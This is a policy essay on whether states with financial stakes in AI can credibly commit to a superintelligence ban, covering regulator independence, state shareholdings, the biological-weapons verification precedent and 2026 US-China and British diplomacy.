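Japan's old nuclear regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, parliament replaced it with an independent authority. In 2024 the new authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. But in 2023, parliament had moved the rule on how long reactors may operate into a law that the economy ministry administers. The regulator could keep a particular reactor shut, but the ministry had regained a decision that affected the whole industry, as a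 superintelligence ban would.

#### The offshore-drilling agency

The Minerals Management Service inspected American offshore oil rigs and collected government revenue from the companies that operated them. A month after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, causing a spill of about 4.9 million barrels, the interior secretary announced that he would split the agency. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) observes that this decision suggests the government thought separate agencies would have made the accident less likely.

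The details don't fit that explanation well, because the agency's revenue and offshore programmes were already largely separate. They shared a director, but the revenue programme was run mainly from Colorado, while two-thirds of the offshore staff worked on the Gulf of Mexico. Another explanation is that the agency did what politicians wanted. According to *Why Agencies Fail*, members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to issue drilling permits quickly.

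*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) disputes the idea that competing missions caused this failure and those of Japan's nuclear regulator and American financial regulators. It argues that keeping two missions in one agency can work better than separating them. A Cato Institute review describes the book as an account of how political pressure, as well as an agency's design, can determine whether the agency performs well or badly. After a disaster, people notice that the agency that failed had two missions, but they don't count the agencies with two missions that had no disaster.

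This suggests that separation would help with AI, but its benefits are easy to overrate. If legislators want AI to grow, they can press a separate regulator as hard as they pressed the drilling agency. Separation may also leave the regulator with less information. Developers voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models, and they might be less willing if its only job were to find reasons to stop them. A legal right to inspect would solve that problem. A rule like Thailand's, which keeps officials with conflicts of interest off its tobacco committee, would be a useful addition because it also covers the people who shape policy.

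### What the Supreme Court changed

American regulators lost much of their protection against dismissal by the president on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. It overruled a 1935 decision that had let Congress limit such dismissals to cases of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses it.

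The ruling directly covers only one commission, but similar protections at dozens of others now stand on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In the court's view, an agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules for private parties, judges cases against them or sues them in federal court. A regulator enforcing a superintelligence ban would do at least one of these and probably all three.

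On the same day, the court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator would lack. Brookings (2016) ranks central banks as the strongest kind of commitment device, ahead of clear targets and formal public advice. American law now seems to allow such a device only for monetary policy. Fixed terms for regulators helped offset state ownership in European telecoms, but the United States can no longer rely on them.

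Congress can still constrain a commission in other ways, according to the Congressional Research Service. It can require a minimum number of members to be present, demand more than a simple majority, or refuse to confirm the president's nominees. These measures slow everything a commission does, so their effect on a ban depends on what happens when the commission doesn't act. Suppose the law forbids superintelligence unless five of seven commissioners approve an exemption. A president who dismissed three of them could not get an exemption until the Senate confirmed replacements. But if five votes were also needed to prosecute a developer, the same dismissals would stop enforcement. Congress should therefore set a high threshold for exemptions and a low one for enforcement.

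A ban could also let state governments and private citizens sue violators, as some environmental laws do. This matters because a president can ignore a ban without repealing it. Congress passed a law in 2024 that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it through most of 2025 while he arranged a sale.

### Changing what the state owns

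A state can also try to reduce its stake before it passes a ban. The table uses the same invented country, where a ban cuts the value of a $500 billion AI sector by 40 per cent. The state owns 10 per cent of the sector, worth $50 billion, and taxes profits at 20 per cent. If profits fall in line with share prices, companies lose $250 billion in profits before tax. Shareholders bear $200 billion of that loss and the treasury bears $50 billion.

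| What the state does | Loss on shares | Loss of future tax | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its AI shares in a ministry | $20bn | $50bn | $70bn |
| Moves them to a separate, passive fund | $20bn | $50bn | $70bn |
| Swaps them for an index with a fifth in AI | $4bn | $50bn | $54bn |
| Owns no shares and taxes profits at 28% | $0 | $70bn | $70bn |
| Sells its shares before the ban | $0 | $50bn | $50bn |

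Even with these changes, a state that banned superintelligence would still lose ordinary tax revenue, which is the largest part of its loss. But the changes may affect how strongly officials feel that loss.

#### A passive fund

Kalash wants a fund to hold the state's shares, separate from any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI. The fund would have few or no votes, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a narrow financial mandate. Its returns could stay in the fund instead of going into the general budget. Regulators and courts would apply the same safety and liability rules to every company, whoever owned it.

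Under this design the state loses as much as before, but next year's hospital funding doesn't depend on the money. The American stake in Intel meets only part of the standard. The government has largely given up its freedom to vote its shares as it chooses, but the Commerce Department, which holds them, also licenses chip exports.

Keeping a fund passive may be harder than setting it up. The Wilson Center's *Building a US Sovereign Fund* suggests that private managers could run the investments, as they do for American public pension funds. It also suggests giving the fund some power to speed up infrastructure permits, which would make the investor a promoter as well. Ma (2026), in *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, thinks good design can keep ownership and regulation from conflicting, but wants governments to reinvest the proceeds in national capabilities. If those include more computing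 centres, the fund will increase the state's stake every year.

A later government could also change the fund's rules. Iqbal recommends settling in advance which commitments survive an election, who may sell the shares and when, and how the state records conflicts between its decisions as owner and as regulator. A public record would help a court or a journalist find out if a minister had favoured the fund, though it would not prevent the favouritism. The design's main drawback is that a fund without votes cannot tell a company to slow down, so the state has to rely on the law.

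#### An index or a tax

Holding an index spreads the risk, and in the invented country it cuts the loss on shares by four-fifths. It helps less as AI companies make up more of the stock market.

A 28 per cent tax on profits exposes the treasury to the same loss as the present tax and shareholding combined. But share prices already reflect investors' hopes for superintelligence, so a state that owns shares sees a loss on the day it passes a ban. A developer that makes no profit pays no profit tax, so banning its future product takes nothing out of this year's budget. A ban therefore probably looks less expensive to a state that only taxes developers than to one that owns shares in them, provided the ban passes before the profits arrive.

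#### Selling first

A state that sells its AI shares before a ban avoids the loss the ban would cause and would not profit from repeal. But selling them all the week before would look like insider dealing, and announcing the sale in advance would lower the share price.

Company executives in the United States have a similar problem and can use trading plans, which they set up in advance and follow regardless of what they later learn. Before deciding whether to propose a ban, a state could likewise announce that it would sell a twelfth of its AI shares every month for a year. But the buyers would still have a reason to lobby against a ban, and the state would still have its growth targets and half-built data centres.

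### Why a rival would still doubt the promise

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The government owned the whole programme, so no company had to be forced to stop, and no investor lobbied against the decision. His advisers also thought biological weapons added little for a country that had nuclear ones. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years, and Nixon turned over part of the programme's main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to cancer research.

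The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its bioweapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug developer and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

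Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme too. Nixon's promise was sincere and his government owned all the laboratories, but it still failed to persuade the people it most needed to. American compliance was also imperfect, as a Senate investigation found in 1975 that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the president's order.

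Neither side had shareholders, so financial interest cannot explain the cheating. Soviet leaders broke the treaty because they wanted the weapons and thought nobody would catch them. Rivals would doubt a superintelligence ban because a state might likewise want the technology and expect to develop it undetected. If a state runs a laboratory itself, it can classify the budget, the buildings and the staff. Private companies are harder to hide. A listed developer has to tell investors what it spends, its employees change jobs, and its competitors watch what it buys. Nationalising developers might make it easier for a state to stop them, but harder for rivals to check that it had.

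### What the ban would have to cover

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids biological agents in types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. This wording lets countries make vaccines, but inspectors would have to judge the purpose of the work. A fermenter full of anthrax might belong to a weapons factory or a vaccine plant. Japan's whalers took advantage of a similar exemption for research.

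A test of purpose would be even weaker for superintelligence. A vaccine laboratory needs only a little anthrax, so a large quantity is suspicious, but a laboratory that builds even one superintelligent system to study how to control it has already built what the ban forbids. The ban would therefore need to limit what systems can do, or the computing power used to train them, whatever the researchers intend. Safety researchers could still work on weaker models.

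These limits would have to bind government laboratories by name, including military and intelligence ones. If the American ban covered only a "person or entity", Beijing could reasonably question whether it applied to the Pentagon. China would need an equally explicit rule, because its state-backed investors and laboratories are closely tied to its government.

Finally, somebody outside the state would have to check that it was obeying the ban. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits ended within a few years without reaching Russia's military laboratories. Countries then spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001,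 arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

That objection would be stronger for AI, because the designs of the leading models are among the most valuable trade secrets in the world, and a state that owns shares in a developer has a stake in those secrets. Inspectors might avoid much of the problem by checking how many chips a data centre contains and how it uses them, without seeing the model. But developers keep getting the same ability from less computing power, so inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller data centres.

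### The American and Chinese talks

US and Chinese statements on AI fall well short of these requirements. Trump and Xi's AI talks in Beijing in May 2026 ended with nothing signed, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September the two governments held their first formal dialogue on AI, and the United States proposed that each notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The same week, Trump promised at the United Nations to reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI and wrote online that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is", according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

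Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The missing definition matters because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hold back innovation.

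Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said after Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. He also said that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves them free to develop it. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how it would work.

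A system for reporting incidents would be a modest start. It would give each government practice in disclosing embarrassing information to the other, though it would not reveal a secret laboratory. At the Security Council in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then developing ways for governments to verify each other's promises. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention included no way to verify compliance.

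### Britain's Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has gone further than Trump or Xi in describing the danger. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that AI which improves itself without human direction could be a tipping point. He wants Britain to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

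The first guardrail could amount to a superintelligence ban if governments took it literally. Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government that permitted only systems people could control would have to refuse more powerful ones until that proof existed. But the announcement does not include this requirement or mention government laboratories or penalties. The independent experts would check developers, but the biological weapons case suggests that rivals would most want to check the state.

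Britain's position weakens its case. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI with a dual mandate to pursue the technology's opportunities and manage it safely. His government also puts an international agreement ahead of a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain hosts Google DeepMind and could legislate first to show that it is willing to make a sacrifice, but it has chosen not to. Waiting does make sense if a British law would only drive developers abroad.

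Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker, as Stanciuc reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). He will have to deal with American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting.

### Would fear for its own survival keep a state honest?

Xi and Burnham both insist on human control, and both could mean it without caring about safety for its own sake. A system that nobody can control would threaten the Communist Party's rule just as surely as it would threaten British democracy. If leaders believed this, no shareholding would change their minds, and a ban would have the motivational credibility that Shepsle described.

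A simple calculation supports this argument up to a point. Suppose a rival has really stopped, and a state is deciding whether to build superintelligence in secret. Success would bring a benefit W, a disaster would do harm D, and leaders put the chance of disaster at q. Cheating is worthwhile only if q is less than W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as success is good, leaders will cheat only if they think the chance of disaster is below 10 per cent. If the state's AI investments make success 5 per cent more valuable, the threshold rises only to 10.4 per cent, so the investments hardly affect the decision.

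If the rival has not stopped, however, the state faces the risk of disaster from the rival's project whatever it does. Stopping its own project removes only the risk which that project would add, and the state may also lose the race. Leahy and Alfour's claim that any country gains from banning superintelligence alone is weakest here, because a frightened government might decide that its best chance of survival was to build a safer system first. The kings North and Weingast describe also broke their promises to survive. Fear of superintelligence is therefore a much stronger reason to keep a ban that each side can verify than one that rests on trust.

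Leaders may also want superintelligence because they want control. A ruler who expects to command such a system could see it as the best protection against enemies at home and abroad. The phrase Xi used in September, "always under human control", is compatible with building superintelligence if one believes the right people will be in charge of it.

Much therefore depends on q, and a state's investments could still lead ministers to underestimate it. Experience may not correct the mistake. North, quoting the economist Frank Hahn, writes that people can hold a theory indefinitely without meeting an event that makes them change it. The event that changes ministers' minds about superintelligence might be the disaster itself.

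Governments would have to rely on evidence from weaker systems and trust whoever produced it. Burnham has offered other countries help from the AI Security Institute, which could give Washington and Beijing test results that neither had produced alone. Chinese officials may doubt an institute that belongs to a British ministry that also promotes the AI industry. They might believe the results if their own scientists could repeat the tests.
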